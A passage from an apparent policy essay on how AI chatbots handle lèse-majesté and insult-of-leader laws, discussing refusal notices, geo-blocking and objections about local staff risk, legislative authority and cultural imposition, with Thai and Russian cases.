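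A company can easily write a notice when its lawyers have ordered a filter, but this is much harder when the refusal comes from training, because nobody knows which law, if any, caused it. Gemini 3 Pro's mentions of lèse-majesté closely resemble the notice the Board is asking for, but a reliable notice has to come from the filter or instruction that blocked the answer. For learned refusals, companies would do better to look for differences in how their models treat different leaders and publish what they find. Suzor also wants independent experts to keep checking.

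### Three objections

If a company has an office in a country, the police there can arrest its employees. In 2012 a Thai court gave Chiranuch Premchaiporn, who managed the news site Prachatai, a suspended sentence of eight months because a reader's comment about the monarchy had stayed online for 20 days. The Washington Post reported that in 2021 Russian agents went to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow. They threatened her with prison unless the company removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Google soon removed it.

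Nobody should expect an office manager in Bangkok to go to prison over a satirical poem, so the risk to local staff is a very good reason to geo-block. It justifies a worldwide refusal only if the government threatens staff over answers given abroad. A company that expects such threats can serve the country without an office there, or move its staff out before it refuses the government's demands.

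A second objection is that elected parliaments make laws and technology companies don't. This objection is strong in Germany, where a company that dislikes the special protection for politicians can challenge it in independent courts, and should obey if it loses. It is weaker in Thailand, where a junta set the present penalties and a court dissolved the party that had campaigned on amending them. In either country, the right to legislate covers people in that country, not a chatbot's answers in Brisbane.

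The last objection is that an American company that lets people mock the Thai king is imposing American values on Thailand. This is partly true, because no default is neutral and the people who choose it mostly live in California. But the chatbot mocks the king only when someone asks it to, and that person may well be Thai. Training the model to refuse imposes more, because a Bangkok firm that wants a respectful chatbot can add a line to a permissive model's system prompt, while a Thai satirist would struggle to remove a trained refusal.
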